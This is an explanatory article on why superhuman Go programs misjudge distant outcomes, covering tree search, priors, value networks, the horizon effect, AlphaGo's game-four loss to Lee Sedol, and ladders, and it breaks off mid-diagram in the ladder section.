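# Long-range evaluation failures in superhuman Go programs

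## How Go programs judge positions they cannot read to the end

Go is a board game in which two players compete to control more of a grid. Computer programs have played it better than any human since 2016, but they still misjudge some positions badly. They rate the losing side as almost certain to win, sometimes until shortly before it loses, dozens of moves after the move that decided the game. DeepMind's AlphaGo lost one game of its 2016 match against the Korean professional Lee Sedol after a misjudgment of this kind. Other strong programs misplay the ladder, a chase across the board that is among the first things human beginners learn. KataGo, a free program, rates large ring-shaped groups of stones as safe when the opponent can already capture them.

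A program may misjudge such a position because the outcome lies too many moves ahead, because similar positions rarely came up in its training, or both. Telling these causes apart requires a little knowledge of Go and a fair amount about how the programs judge positions.

### Stones, liberties and eyes

Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a 19×19 grid. Stones do not move once placed. The empty intersections next to a stone along the grid lines are its *liberties*. Connected stones of one colour form a *group*, which shares its liberties and is captured as a whole. A player captures an enemy group by filling its last liberty, and then removes its stones from the board. The game ends when both players pass or one resigns. Under the Chinese rules, each player scores one point for every intersection they occupy or surround, and White usually receives 7.5 extra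 points for moving second.

A group becomes permanently safe by making two *eyes*, which are separate empty points that the group encloses completely. Most rule sets forbid a move that leaves the player's own stone without a liberty, unless the move captures. An attacker can capture a group with one eye by filling all its outside liberties and then playing inside the eye, which is legal because that last move captures the group. This never works against a group with two eyes, because each eye is still a liberty when the attacker plays in the other.

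In some positions, the players could take turns capturing a single stone forever. The *ko* rule prevents this by forbidding immediate recapture, so a player who wants the stone back must first make a threat elsewhere that the opponent has to answer. The outcome of a fight over one group can therefore depend on how many threats each side has in distant parts of the board.

These rules explain why the fate of a large group can stay open, or stay hidden, for a hundred moves. Suppose a surrounded group has no eyes but twenty liberties. The attacker needs twenty moves to capture it, and because the players alternate, 39 moves go by from the first of these to the last. Usually the attacker does not start, because if both players regard the group as dead, moves elsewhere are worth more. The stones then stay on the board while play continues. The surrounding stones may also lack two eyes, in which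 case the two sides are in a capturing race. If each side has four liberties, whoever moves first wins, but a side with five liberties against four wins even if it moves second. A big group can border several enemy groups, and then its life depends on several races, on possible connections between the groups and perhaps on a ko. A group's *moves-to-capture* is the number of moves from the last chance to save it until its capture.

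The ladder is the simplest example of a distant outcome. The diagram below shows one on a small 9×9 board, where X is Black and O is White. White began with a single stone at C3, next to black stones at B3, C2 and D2.

```
9  . . . . . . . X *
8  . . . . . . X O O
7  . . . . . X O O X
6  . . . . X O O X .
5  . . . X O O X . .
4  . . X O O X . . .
3  . X O O X . . . .
2  . . X X . . . . .
1  . . . . . . . . .
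   A B C D E F G H J
```

Black starts the chase at C4, which leaves the white stone one liberty. White runs to D3 and has two. Black takes one at E3, White runs to D4, Black plays D5, White E4, Black F4, and so on up the diagonal. Each white move gains a liberty, which Black's next move removes. At the edge White can no longer gain one, and Black captures twelve stones with move 23 of the sequence, at the starred point J9. If White already has a stone at G7, White escapes, because the run to G6 connects with it. The group then has three liberties, and Black is left with a string of weak stones. On a full-sized board the same ladder takes 63 moves, but a person can glance along the diagonal for a white stone in the way instead of reading each move.

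### Five programs

AlphaGo learned first from human games and then from games against itself (*self-play*). In October 2015 it beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, according to *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016). In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol 4–1, according to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on game-playing programs.

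AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, dropped the human games and learned only from self-play, starting with random moves. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that it won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee, under the same time limits. It also won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, an intermediate version that had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online.

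DeepMind released neither program, and other groups rebuilt the method from the published descriptions. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reports that an early model of ELF OpenGo, Facebook's version, won all twenty games against four professionals from the world's top thirty. The program had 50 seconds a move, and the humans had no time limit. Leela Zero is a volunteer project, trained over several years on computers that its supporters lent. An April 2018 version lost to ELF OpenGo by 980 games to 18, but the project's last networks were much stronger than ELF in the tests reported in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020). Wu's own program, KataGo, won between 239 and 254 games in each of three 400-game matches against ELF OpenGo, after training with about one-fiftieth of the computation. The evidence that Leela Zero and KataGo are superhuman is indirect, since it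 rests on beating a program that beat professionals, but the margins leave little doubt.

### Policy network, value network and tree search

A program could in principle play perfectly by reading every line of play to the end of the game. Silver and colleagues estimate the number of lines at roughly *bᵈ*, where *b* is the number of legal moves in a position and *d* is the length of the game. For Go, they take *b* as about 250 and *d* as about 150, which gives about 10³⁶⁰ lines. As Plaat describes, game programs have therefore long combined a search function, which looks some way ahead, with an evaluation function, which scores the positions where the search stops.

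In AlphaGo and its successors, neural networks evaluate positions and guide the search. The *policy network* takes a board position and gives each legal move a probability of being worth playing. This probability, assigned before the program reads ahead, is the move's *prior*. The *value network* estimates who will win from a given position. In the 2016 AlphaGo these were two separate networks. The policy network learned to imitate strong amateurs from about 29 million positions on an internet Go server, and it predicted the human's move 57% of the time. DeepMind also trained a stronger policy network through self-play, but the imitating one worked better inside the search. Silver and colleagues suppose this is because humans choose among a wider range of promising moves. AlphaGo Zero and later programs use a single network with two outputs, which are still called the policy network and value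 network for convenience.

The search itself, *Monte Carlo tree search*, builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. In AlphaGo Zero it works like this:

1. The program starts at the current position and moves down the tree, at each position choosing the move with the highest score under a formula given below, until it arrives at a position not yet in the tree.
2. The network evaluates this new position once. It supplies a prior for every legal move there and an estimate of the winner.
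3. The program carries that estimate back up the path, averages it into the record of each move along the way, and adds one to each of those moves' counts.
4. After a set number of rounds the program plays the move with the highest count.

One round of the first three steps is a *visit*, which some papers call a rollout or a playout. AlphaGo Zero made 1,600 visits per move in training, which took about 0.4 seconds. The 2016 AlphaGo also used *fast playouts*. A much cruder policy played a simulated game to the finish from the position at the end of each path, and the program averaged the result and the value network's estimate with equal weight. AlphaGo Zero doesn't use fast playouts, so its search reaches the end of a game only when the tree itself extends that far.

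A program's *win estimate* can mean either the value network's output for the current position alone or the average of that network's outputs over all the positions the search has examined. The average is normally better, but it does not remove an error that all the outputs share.

The rule for choosing which move to follow, in the first step, gives each move the score

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average so far of the value estimates beneath the move, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win) for the player choosing. P is the move's prior, n is the number of visits it has received, and N is the total number of visits to all moves in the position. The constant c sets the weight of the second term. AlphaGo used 5, ELF OpenGo 1.5 and KataGo 1.1. The second term gives a bonus to moves that the policy network rates highly and the search has visited little, and it shrinks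 as a move's visits accumulate.

Take a position with two moves, A and B, after 100 visits, with c at 1.5. The square root of 100 is 10.

| Move | Q | P | n | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.80 | 90 | 1.5 × 0.80 × 10 / 91 = 0.13 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 10 | 1.5 × 0.20 × 10 / 11 = 0.27 | 0.37 |

Move A has the better average, but B has the higher score, so the next visit goes to B. If that visit ends in a bad position, valued at −0.30, B's average drops to 0.06 and its score to 0.31, and the search goes back to A. If the visit had gone well, B would have received more visits and might eventually have overtaken A.

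The prior matters most for a move that the search has not tried. AlphaGo Zero starts such a move with Q at zero. If B's prior were 0.01 instead of 0.20, and A's average held at 0.20, the search would first visit B only after about 350 visits to A. A prior much smaller than 0.01 can keep a good move out of the search altogether.

### What the networks learn from

AlphaGo Zero's training alternates between playing and fitting. The current program plays thousands of games against itself, using the full search for every move. For each position the program stores two things: the share of visits that each move received, written π, and the eventual winner of the game, written z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to make the following quantity small:

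loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + k‖θ‖²

The first term compares the value network's estimate v with the actual result. The second compares the policy network's probabilities p with the visit shares, summed over the legal moves, and is smallest when the two agree. The third, with a small constant k, discourages very large parameters. The policy network therefore learns to give immediately the answer that the search needed 1,600 visits to find, and the improved network makes the next search stronger. KataGo's loss has the same structure, with a slightly different penalty for wrong predictions of the winner. Wu added further targets, including the final owner of every point on the board. A win or loss alone doesn't show which region the network misjudged, but the ownership target does.

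The important part of AlphaGo Zero's loss function for long-range judgment is z, the final result of the game. Every position gets this result as its target, whether it comes three moves before the end or three hundred. Many other learning systems shrink a reward for each step of delay. At a factor of 0.99 per move, a result 200 moves away would count for about 13% of its full size. AlphaGo Zero's loss function has no such factor. If a group is past saving at move 60 and its capture at move 220 loses the game, the positions at moves 60 and 219 are both labeled with that loss.

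There are two mild practical exceptions. Games stop after 722 moves, which is far longer than a normal game. The program also resigns games it evaluates as lost, to save computation. Silver and colleagues had it play a tenth of the games to the end without resigning, and set the resignation threshold so that it could have won fewer than 5% of the games it resigned.

More seriously, z records who won when the program played itself, not who would have won with perfect play. If neither side notices that a group is dead, the attacker never captures it, and the game goes into the training data as evidence that the group was alive. Each game also provides only a single win or loss to learn from.

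How the result comes to inform early moves is less clear than the formula suggests. Tian and colleagues expected the network to learn the end of the game first and the opening last. At the start of training, the search can tell good from bad only in the last few moves, where it reaches finished games and can count the score. Once the network has learned those positions, the search can use them to judge slightly earlier ones, and so on back to the opening. To test this, they tracked how often ELF OpenGo's preferred moves matched those of a stronger model at different stages of the game. Moves 1 to 60 did lag behind, but moves 61 to 120 and 121 to 180 improved at nearly the same rate. Distance from the end therefore slowed learning less than they had expected, at least in ordinary positions.

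### Three limits behind the word "horizon"

People who write about these failures often say that the danger lay "beyond the program's horizon", a phrase from computer chess. Hans Berliner named the *horizon effect* in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner, 1973) and developed the idea in a doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974). The chess programs of the time searched to a fixed depth and then applied a simple evaluation, mostly a count of the pieces. Berliner wrote in the thesis that for such a program "reality exists in terms of the output of the static evaluation function", so anything the function could not detect in the last position searched had no effect on the program's choice of move.

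Berliner's best-known example is a white bishop that Black's pawns are about to trap. The program looks three half-moves ahead (White, Black, White) and then checks for captures. If the bishop retreats at once, Black's pawn advances and shuts it in, and the program finds that the bishop is lost. If White first pushes a pawn that Black has to take, the bishop retreats on the third half-move, where the search stops. The pawn advance that traps the bishop is not a capture, so the final check misses it, and the program calculates that giving up a pawn has saved the bishop. One turn later the threat is still there, and the program looks for something else to give away. Berliner had seen programs repeat this for five or six moves in a row, turning a winning position into a hopeless one. Programs also make the opposite error, taking a small gain within their search depth and spoiling a larger one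 that needs more time.

Looking slightly further ahead does not solve the problem. Richard Greenblatt's 1960s chess program extended each new best line by two half-moves to check whether the benefit lasted. This exposed threats that needed one move, but the program still missed threats that needed two.

Modern Go programs also stop reading at some point and rely on an evaluation, so they have a *search horizon* in Berliner's sense, although its depth varies. Each visit adds one position to the tree. If there were two plausible moves at every turn, 1,600 visits would cover about ten moves ahead, and the 80,000 or so that ELF OpenGo made per move against the professionals would cover about sixteen. In a forced sequence, where the policy network puts nearly all its probability on one move, the same number of visits reaches far deeper, and about sixty could follow a ladder across the board. Depth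 therefore depends on the priors. It also depends on the constant c, and Tian and colleagues note that too high a value spreads the search out and reduces its effective depth.

Berliner's programs evaluated chess positions by counting pieces, so their evaluations left out anything the search missed. A Go program's value network has learned from the results of whole games, so its evaluation can reflect a danger fifty moves away if the network has learned to recognize that kind of danger. A long-range error survives in a Go program only if the search stops too early and the value network misjudges the positions where the search stops.

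One reason the network can be wrong is distance on the board, as distinct from distance in time. The networks work through layers of small filters, most of which combine a point with its eight immediate neighbours. Information therefore moves only one point in most layers, and crossing the board takes 18 steps. The policy network in the 2016 AlphaGo paper has one wider filter, which covers two points in each direction, followed by eleven ordinary ones. A stone more than 13 points away could therefore not affect the probability it gave to a move, except through input features computed in advance, such as the outcome of ladders. AlphaGo Zero's smaller network has 39 such layers and its larger one 79, enough to cross the board at least twice. Wu still considered the "limited perceptual radius" of these filters a handicap and gave KataGo *global pooling*, which computes averages and maxima over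 the entire board and feeds them back to every point. In two-day training runs, the version without it needed about 1.6 times as much training to reach the same strength.

A network with enough layers to carry information across the board may still be unable to use it. A long group can wind about, so that two of its stones are ten points apart on the grid but forty apart along the chain that connects them. If the network has to pass the information that an eye exists from stone to stone, it needs enough layers to cover the length of the chain, and each evaluation has only a fixed number. Global pooling may not help much here, because an average over the board does not show which stones are connected.

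The remaining limit is how often self-play produces a given kind of position. The first AlphaGo Zero run played 4.9 million games, KataGo's main run in 2019 played 4.2 million, and ELF OpenGo played about 20 million. But all of each program's games come from that program and its recent predecessors, playing moves that they rate highly. AlphaGo Zero varies its choices for the first 30 moves of a game, then always plays the move its search visited most. It also adds random noise to the priors at the current position so that every move has some chance of a visit, but the search discards nearly all the moves that the noise promotes. Training uses only the latest 500,000 games, so a shape that the program has stopped playing drops out of the data. The older AlphaGo had a cruder safeguard. Each game that supplied a position for its value network contained one random legal move, and the training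 position came right after it.

Early in ELF OpenGo's training, the network overrated White's chances, so Black resigned too soon. The self-play games quickly became less varied, which could have reinforced the error. The system recovered because it trained on equal numbers of Black and White wins.

A Go program can make a confident estimate that collapses late because its search is too shallow, its network can't relate distant parts of the board, or it rarely saw that type of position in training. Each cause has a different remedy. More visits deepen the search without changing the network, while more layers or global pooling extend the network's reach. Adding training games from a rare type of position changes its frequency but not the number of moves to the outcome, so this is the most direct test of whether rarity or distance causes the failure. Ladders are a useful first case because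 they take many moves to play out, stretch across the board and are familiar to every human player.

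## AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, game four: moves 78 to 101

On 13 March 2016 AlphaGo lost the fourth game of its match against Lee Sedol, who had lost the first three. The game contains the best-known misjudgment by a strong Go program, which did not involve a ladder. Most accounts attribute the loss to Lee's move 78, to which AlphaGo's policy network had assigned a very low probability. But the move does not fully explain the loss, because AlphaGo still had a good answer to it. AlphaGo chose a different answer, and its win estimate stayed high for several more moves. When the estimate fell, AlphaGo played a series of very poor moves.

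### From the wedge to the resignation

AlphaGo played Black. Lee took territory along the edges and in the corners, while AlphaGo built up strength facing the top and the centre. From move 40 Lee placed stones inside that area. If those stones died, AlphaGo would have enough territory there to win, and by move 76 commentators thought Lee's position was close to hopeless. The diagram shows the upper and central part of the board just before move 78, with X for Black and O for White.

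```
18  . . . . . . . . . X . . . .
17  O X . X . . . O O X . . . .
16  X O . X O . . . X X . X . .
15  . . O X . . . . X O . . . .
14  . O X . . . . X O O . . . .
13  . O X . . O . . X O . . . .
12  O X O . . . . X X O . . . .
11  O X . . . X * X O X O O O .
10  X . . X . a b . O X X X O .
 9  . X . . O . X . O . . . . .
 8  . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
    E F G H J K L M N O P Q R S
```

White played move 78 at L11, a *wedge* between the black stones at K11 and M11. The Chinese professional Gu Li, who had not foreseen it, called it a "divine move".

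AlphaGo replied at K10, marked *a*. This supported K11 but left the wedge stone both its liberties, at L10 and L12. White 80 at M10 took a liberty from the black stones on the other side, and Black 81 at L12 left the wedge stone with one liberty. White did not rescue it but played 82 at K12, which joined the stone at K13 and put pressure on the black stones on either side. Black could have captured the wedge stone immediately but waited until move 91.

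Black 83 at N8 and 85 at P8 started a fight lower down, which commentators considered reasonable. White answered at O9 and P9. White 86, at P9, left a single liberty to four black stones on the right (O10, O11, P10 and Q10), which AlphaGo had earlier allowed White to cut off. AlphaGo's next eight moves were these:

| Black's moves | What they did |
|---|---|
| 87 Q9, 89 R9, 93 S9, 101 T9 | Extended the four surrounded stones to the edge of the board |
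| 91 L10 | Captured the wedge stone |
| 95 Q13, 99 P15 | Placed single stones on the upper right; White played elsewhere both times |
| 97 C4 | Placed a stone between white stones at B4 and D4; White 98 at C5 left it one liberty |

The four stones had become eight, and White captured them all at move 176. Earlier, White 92 at J11 had separated Black's central stones from those further left, and White 104 at J10 had connected to the white stone at J9. White had broken out of the area AlphaGo had relied on. Commentators judged Lee ahead by move 92, though the Korean professional An Younggil identified Black 105 as the final losing move. AlphaGo resigned after White's move 180.

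American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016) gives the version most people remember, in which Lee played a brilliant move 78 and AlphaGo made a mistake at move 79. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, was more cautious at that day's press conference. He said that Lee's play had pressured AlphaGo into mistakes and, according to The Korea Times (2017), that the team was "not sure what happened yet".

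### What the win estimates show

During the game, Hassabis tweeted that the mistake came at move 79 but AlphaGo's evaluation did not reflect it until about move 87. He then clarified that he meant only the value network's output, which was "around 70% at move 79 and then dived on move 87", as quoted in WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016).

The tweet doesn't specify how far the estimate fell or whether 70% was the network's output for the position on the board or an average over the positions the search had examined. AlphaGo was set to resign when its win estimate dropped below 20%, and it played on for more than ninety moves. If that rule applied throughout, the estimate probably fell to between 20% and 70% at move 87 and dropped below 20% only much later.

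Eight moves separate the two estimates, which is not very far for a program of this kind. AlphaGo also had several chances to detect the problem, because it searched again before moves 81, 83 and 85, each time from a position nearer to the one where the estimate fell. A member called yoyoma posted a chart of thinking times on a later page of the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*. AlphaGo took about its usual minute over move 79 and clearly longer over move 87. yoyoma inferred that the program spent extra time when its evaluation changed suddenly, but not merely because the opponent had played an unexpected move.

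### Did move 78 work?

Most analysts concluded that move 78 did not win by force. If it had, AlphaGo's position would already have been bad and no reply would have helped. But AlphaGo had a better reply at L10, marked *b* in the diagram, which leaves the wedge stone one liberty and blocks its path to the white stones at N9, N10 and N11.

The opening page of that thread, which apetresc started in 2016, collects the professionals' verdicts. Kim Myungwan, commenting live for the American Go Association, found no working continuation for White after L10, and neither did Zhang Dongyue, a Chinese professional who looked for one after the game. Cho Hyeyeon, a Korean professional, also thought the wedge failed. Asked about the move afterwards, Lee said that no other move could be found, however hard one searched, and was puzzled by the praise.

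The refutation requires precise play, however. In An Younggil's main line, Black plays L10, White J11, Black J10, White G11, Black F10, White K12 and Black G10. Black needs G10 to prevent White from cutting at H14. One strong amateur in the thread posted several variations in which White broke out after L10, then realized from a video analysis that they all left out G10. An had not noticed L10 while watching the game live. In another analysis posted in the thread, White does better, answering L10 by reducing Black's territory at the top by about ten points and gaining about fifteen on the right. White is then behind, but the game continues.

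Analysis by later programs broadly supports the professionals, with one odd exception. In 2018 an amateur ran a small Leela Zero network on the position and posted the results as *Revisiting Lee Sedol’s match 4 “God move” with Leela Zero for analysis*. Before move 78, the program estimated Black's chance of winning at more than 80% after search. In about five million visits, it never tried White's wedge at L11. The amateur then played the wedge and had Leela Zero choose Black's replies, with up to two million visits each, while White repeated Lee's moves. Like AlphaGo, Leela Zero chose K10 and L12. It first departed from the game at move 83, where it chose L14 instead of AlphaGo's N8. From there it played both sides, and Black won.

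This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that K10 lost the game. K10 may have been an inferior move that still left Black able to win with better play from move 83, which would fit An's judgment that the losing move came as late as 105. But the test has a serious weakness, because the same network played both sides. If Leela Zero misjudged K10 when playing Black, it may also have failed to punish the move when playing White.

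There is less evidence from KataGo. AI Sensei, which sells KataGo-based game reviews, reports in *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) that KataGo would keep a comfortable lead for Black in the continuation, but it gives no win estimates or variations. Some professionals suggested that the wedge could have worked if White had first played G11 and Black had answered it, but neither engine analysis tested that order of moves.

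AlphaGo damaged its position with its replies to move 78, which it chose with the white stone already at L11. Giving the move a low probability beforehand was not harmful by itself, because it is sensible for a program to spend little search on an unsound move.

### What a prior of one in ten thousand does

AlphaGo gave move 78 a probability of one in ten thousand, according to Chris Maddison, a co-author of the AlphaGo paper, in the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*. Google DeepMind gives the same figure on its website. This probability was the move's prior, and the search formula shows how much a prior of that size matters.

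For a move with no visits (n = 0), the formula's bonus of c · P · √N / (1 + n) is c · P · √N. This example uses c = 1.5 and N = 100,000 total visits to the position, which are illustrative values and not AlphaGo's settings in the match.

| Prior P | Bonus before the first visit | Visits out of 100,000 if all moves have equal averages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47 | about 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.47 | about 100 |
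| 0.0001 | 0.05 | about 10 |

Average values run only from −1 to +1, so a bonus of 47 guarantees a visit. In practice, a move with a prior of 0.1 gets its first visit almost at once. A bonus of 0.05 affects the choice between two moves only if they are already nearly equal. If the search starts an untried move at a value 0.10 below the best alternative, a move with a prior of 0.0001 gets its first visit only after about 444,000 visits to the position. With the published AlphaGo value of c = 5, that move's bonus after 100,000 visits would be about 0.16, which is still small.

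The last column follows from the same formula. If several moves have equal averages, the search keeps choosing the one with the largest bonus until the bonuses are equal. The ratio P / (1 + n) is then the same for every move, so each move's share of the visits is roughly equal to its prior. Ten visits are enough to try a move and look at a few replies, but not to work out a fight like the one after move 78, in which one overlooked move changes the result.

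The starting value of an untried move matters a great deal here because White was behind before move 78. If the 2016 AlphaGo started untried moves at zero, as AlphaGo Zero later did, then even L11 would have looked better than White's known moves until the search tried it. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who wrote the Go program Leela and later started Leela Zero, noted that the AlphaGo paper does not give this setting. Pascutto recalled asking Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's lead programmers, about it, but Huang politely ignored the question.

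Pascutto described the problem in *mini-max with Policy and Value network*, a mailing-list discussion that the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita started in 2017. In Pascutto's experience, a move with a prior below 0.1% would not get searched in practice, and such moves regularly turned out to be winning. In one example from Leela, the policy network gave 99.9% to F11 and 0.1% to C1, and every other move rounded to zero. Leela resigned, although O16 would have won by half a point.

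Pascutto had tried to force the search to consider more moves by setting a minimum probability for every move, without success. Visits spent on unlikely moves are no longer available for reading the likely ones, and he could not find a way to widen the search without weakening the program.

A very low prior doesn't rule out a move. AlphaGo's most celebrated move of the match, move 37 of game two, had the same reported prior of one in ten thousand, and AlphaGo still played it. According to Maddison, the search starts from human-like preferences but can overrule them when it finds better results. Pascutto tested that position with Leela, whose network gave the move a prior of about one in 84,000. The leading move received about 1.36 million visits in the search and move 37 received 421, although their win estimates were almost the same, at 53.2% and 52.7%. The researcher Ingo Althöfer reported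 that another program, Crazy Stone, chose move 37 in three of twenty runs, but only if it searched the move early.

The prior of move 78 could still have mattered indirectly. A program can reuse its search tree from one turn to the next, so it usually begins with some analysis of the move its opponent has just played. AlphaGo would have had little to reuse for a move that its search had barely visited. A participant in the forum discussion suggested that this made AlphaGo's reading after the wedge unusually weak. That might explain a poor reply at move 79, but it explains moves 81, 83 and 85 less well, because by then AlphaGo had run a full search with the white stone on the board and its evaluation still did not fall.

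### Why AlphaGo misjudged its replies

David Ormerod, a commentator for the website Go Game Guru, offered an explanation before DeepMind had published any analysis. He argued that tree search saves computation by neglecting lines that look unpromising, and that one of those lines is sometimes critical. This repeats the point about the prior of White's move 78, but it could also explain the second failure, in the moves after K10. AlphaGo would have overrated K10 if White's best continuation included a move to which the policy network gave a low probability, perhaps 82 at K12 or 92 at J11. Nobody has published the priors of those moves, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

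Moves 79 and 87 are only eight moves apart, which makes some such gap likely. Even with four plausible moves at every turn, there would be only about 65,000 sequences of that length, few enough for a large search to cover. The value network's estimate had also fallen by move 87. If the search had given enough visits to the line the players followed, that lower value should have reduced the estimate at move 79. Either the search gave that line too few visits, or it found improvements for Black that AlphaGo did not play. Leela Zero's different choice at move 83 makes the second possibility worth taking seriously.

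Huang gave DeepMind's most specific public account in a talk at Leiden University on 29 June 2016. A viewer's notes on the recording appear in *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, a forum thread started by a user called wineandgolover. On one slide, Huang listed two possible causes, each with a question mark. The first was the horizon effect ("The answer is too deep in the tree"), and the second was a weakness of the value network ("Too few similar positions in the training set"). Huang did not choose between them. Maddison had said in March that it was difficult to tell which weakness had led to the loss.

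The two causes can also work together, because when a value network misevaluates a rare type of position, the search must go deeper to reach one that the network evaluates correctly.

Another possible cause is that the version of AlphaGo described by Silver and colleagues gave equal weight to its value network and its fast playouts. However, a contributor to the same forum discussion noted that DeepMind might have changed this before the match against Lee.

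Combining the value network's estimate with the playout results can hide the fact that one of them shows Black losing. If the value network gives Black a 70% chance of winning and the playouts give 40%, the combined estimate is 55%, and Black still appears to be ahead. Fast playouts are particularly bad at finding refutations that depend on an exact sequence of moves. The simple policy that chose their moves matched a strong human's move about 24% of the time according to the AlphaGo paper, though Huang seems to have corrected this to 30% at Leiden. If White needs four exact moves in a row and the policy finds each of them 30% of the time, fewer than one playout in a hundred will contain the whole sequence.

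In the mailing-list discussion, David Wu, who later wrote KataGo, showed how differently the two halves can fail. He examined a game that Leela had clearly lost as White, but in which its playouts still gave White about a 60% chance of winning. Wu added black stones to settle one part of the board after another, and the drops in White's chances exposed several separate errors. For example, the playouts sometimes let a trapped white group in a corner escape, and they sometimes had Black commit suicide with three stones, which gave White room to make two eyes. Once Wu had settled all of these areas, White's chances fell to a few percent.

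Wu then altered the position so that a large white group in the centre stayed dead but White gained almost everything else on the board. Black was still winning by about five points. This time the playouts were roughly right, giving White a 3% to 10% chance of winning, but the value network gave White 90%. Wu suspected that the network was averaging two very different outcomes. If a group has a 20% chance of living, in which case White wins by 80 points, and an 80% chance of dying, in which case White loses by 5, then White's average lead is 12 points even though White usually loses. Wu thought this might be a systematic weakness in games that depend on the life of one large group.

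The value network contributed to the misjudgment in game four, since the 70% that Hassabis reported was its output. The playouts' share of the evaluation is not public, so they may have made the error worse or partly corrected it. Leela Zero provides some evidence that the error did not depend on them. It learned only from self-play, used no fast playouts, and still answered the wedge with K10. If K10 was a serious mistake, neither the fast playouts nor AlphaGo's training on human games is needed to explain it.

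### The moves after the estimate fell

Moves 87 to 101 look much worse than K10, and they probably have a different cause. AlphaGo chose moves to maximize its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. When it was ahead, this produced safe moves that gave up a few points. When it was behind, losing by one point counted the same as losing by fifty, so it could give up ten points for a move that seemed to make a win slightly more likely.

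A tree search can choose a bad move because it averages over its visits, and some of those go to wrong replies. Suppose a quiet move leaves Black with a 10% chance of winning, while a trick move leaves 5% if White answers correctly and 90% if White doesn't. A perfect search would value the trick at 5%. But if one visit in ten goes to a wrong reply, the trick's average is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 90% = 13.5%, and the program plays it. If Lee then answers correctly, Black's chance falls to 5%. With more visits, the search would concentrate on the correct reply, and the trick's average would fall toward 5%.

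Forcing moves can also postpone a loss, as in the horizon effect that Berliner described in chess. Black played 97 at C4, and White immediately answered at C5. The exchange gained nothing obvious, but it delayed whatever loss the search had found by two moves. Ormerod considered the whole sequence from 87 to 101 typical of programs based on Monte Carlo search. Marc Landgraf, an amateur player who often beat Leela, described a similar game in the mailing-list discussion. Leela estimated its chance of winning at 70% just after a disastrous move, and as its estimate fell, it threw away the rest of the game in what Landgraf called the usual style of such programs.

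Maximizing the chance of winning does not explain all of these moves. Some used up threats that Black could have saved for a later ko fight, which would not improve its odds even against an opponent as fallible as AlphaGo itself. The search must also have misevaluated the replies to those moves. The Leela Zero test's author noticed that Leela Zero, playing Black, did not collapse this way after the wedge, but it went on to win, so the test provides little evidence about how the program plays from behind.

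Early in game five, two days later, AlphaGo, now playing White, made an exchange at moves 58 and 59 that let a group of its own stones die, and observers wondered whether it was collapsing again. DeepMind later had Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten in 2015, write commentaries using the program's own data, and published them in September 2016 (Garlock, 2016, *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”*). *Challenge Match*, the game-five commentary by Fan, Gu and Zhou, notes that AlphaGo's win estimate barely changed at that exchange and that the program "was not confused the way it had been in game 4". The estimate was above 70% by move 68 and 92% at move 144, and AlphaGo won.

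Fan's comparison supports the view that something went wrong inside the program in game four, and that its moves did not just look strange to humans. But a steady estimate is weak evidence of sound judgment, because AlphaGo's estimate also stayed steady for several moves after the wedge. Hassabis acknowledged that AlphaGo also made a bad mistake early in game five. The professional commentator Michael Redmond guessed that it had missed the "tombstone squeeze", a capturing technique that human players learn as a pattern but that requires reading many moves ahead to work out from scratch.

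### How DeepMind fixed the position

At the Leiden talk in June, Huang reported that the latest version of AlphaGo answered move 78 correctly. According to the viewer's notes, this came mostly from further training, with no special repair for the position. In the mailing-list discussion, the Go programmer Hideki Kato recalled a talk in which Hassabis said that the team had used "adversarial learning" to fill holes in the policy network, such as the one that move 78 had exposed. The two accounts differ somewhat, but both are second-hand and may describe parts of the same work.

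The success of further training suggests that poor evaluations or priors caused at least part of the failure, because training does not reduce the number of moves needed to resolve the fight. This favours Huang's second explanation over a pure problem of depth. Depth may still have contributed, since better priors also let a search read further along the important lines. A cleaner test would have given the old networks many more visits at move 79 and, separately, given the new networks the original number of visits. DeepMind has not published such a test.

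AlphaGo misjudged other positions too. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, used the word "delusions" for persistent holes in the program's evaluation, and told Communications of the ACM that the team had collected 100 positions with such errors. The team tried many remedies and eventually relied on trial-and-error learning to correct them. It kept this approach through to AlphaZero, a successor that learned Go, chess and shogi without human games. Silver has traced the delusions to several sources, including the human games from which AlphaGo first learned and the search itself.

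## Ladders in AlphaGo Zero, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and KataGo

A program's mistake in a ladder is much easier to identify than the one that lost AlphaGo's fourth game, where the fighting was so complicated that analyses by professionals and programs still differ on which move was to blame. A ladder has a definite answer, which a beginner can find by looking along a diagonal. Programs stronger than any human have tried to run from ladders they could not escape and have started ladders that failed to capture.

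### One step, repeated across the board

The diagram shows a ladder on a full-sized board after 41 moves, with X for Black and O for White. The ladder starts from a corner position that a Leela Zero user later chose for a test. The letters mark every second column, and Go coordinates skip the letter I.

```
19  . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
18  . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
17  . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
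16  . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . * . . .
15  . . . . . . . . . . . . . . O a . . .
14  . . . . . . . . . . . . . O X X O . .
13  . . . . . . . . . . . . O X X O . . .
12  . . . . . . . . . . . O X X O . . . .
11  . . . . . . . . . . O X X O . . . . .
10  . . . . . . . . . O X X O . . . . . .
 9  . . . . . . . . O X X O . . . . . . .
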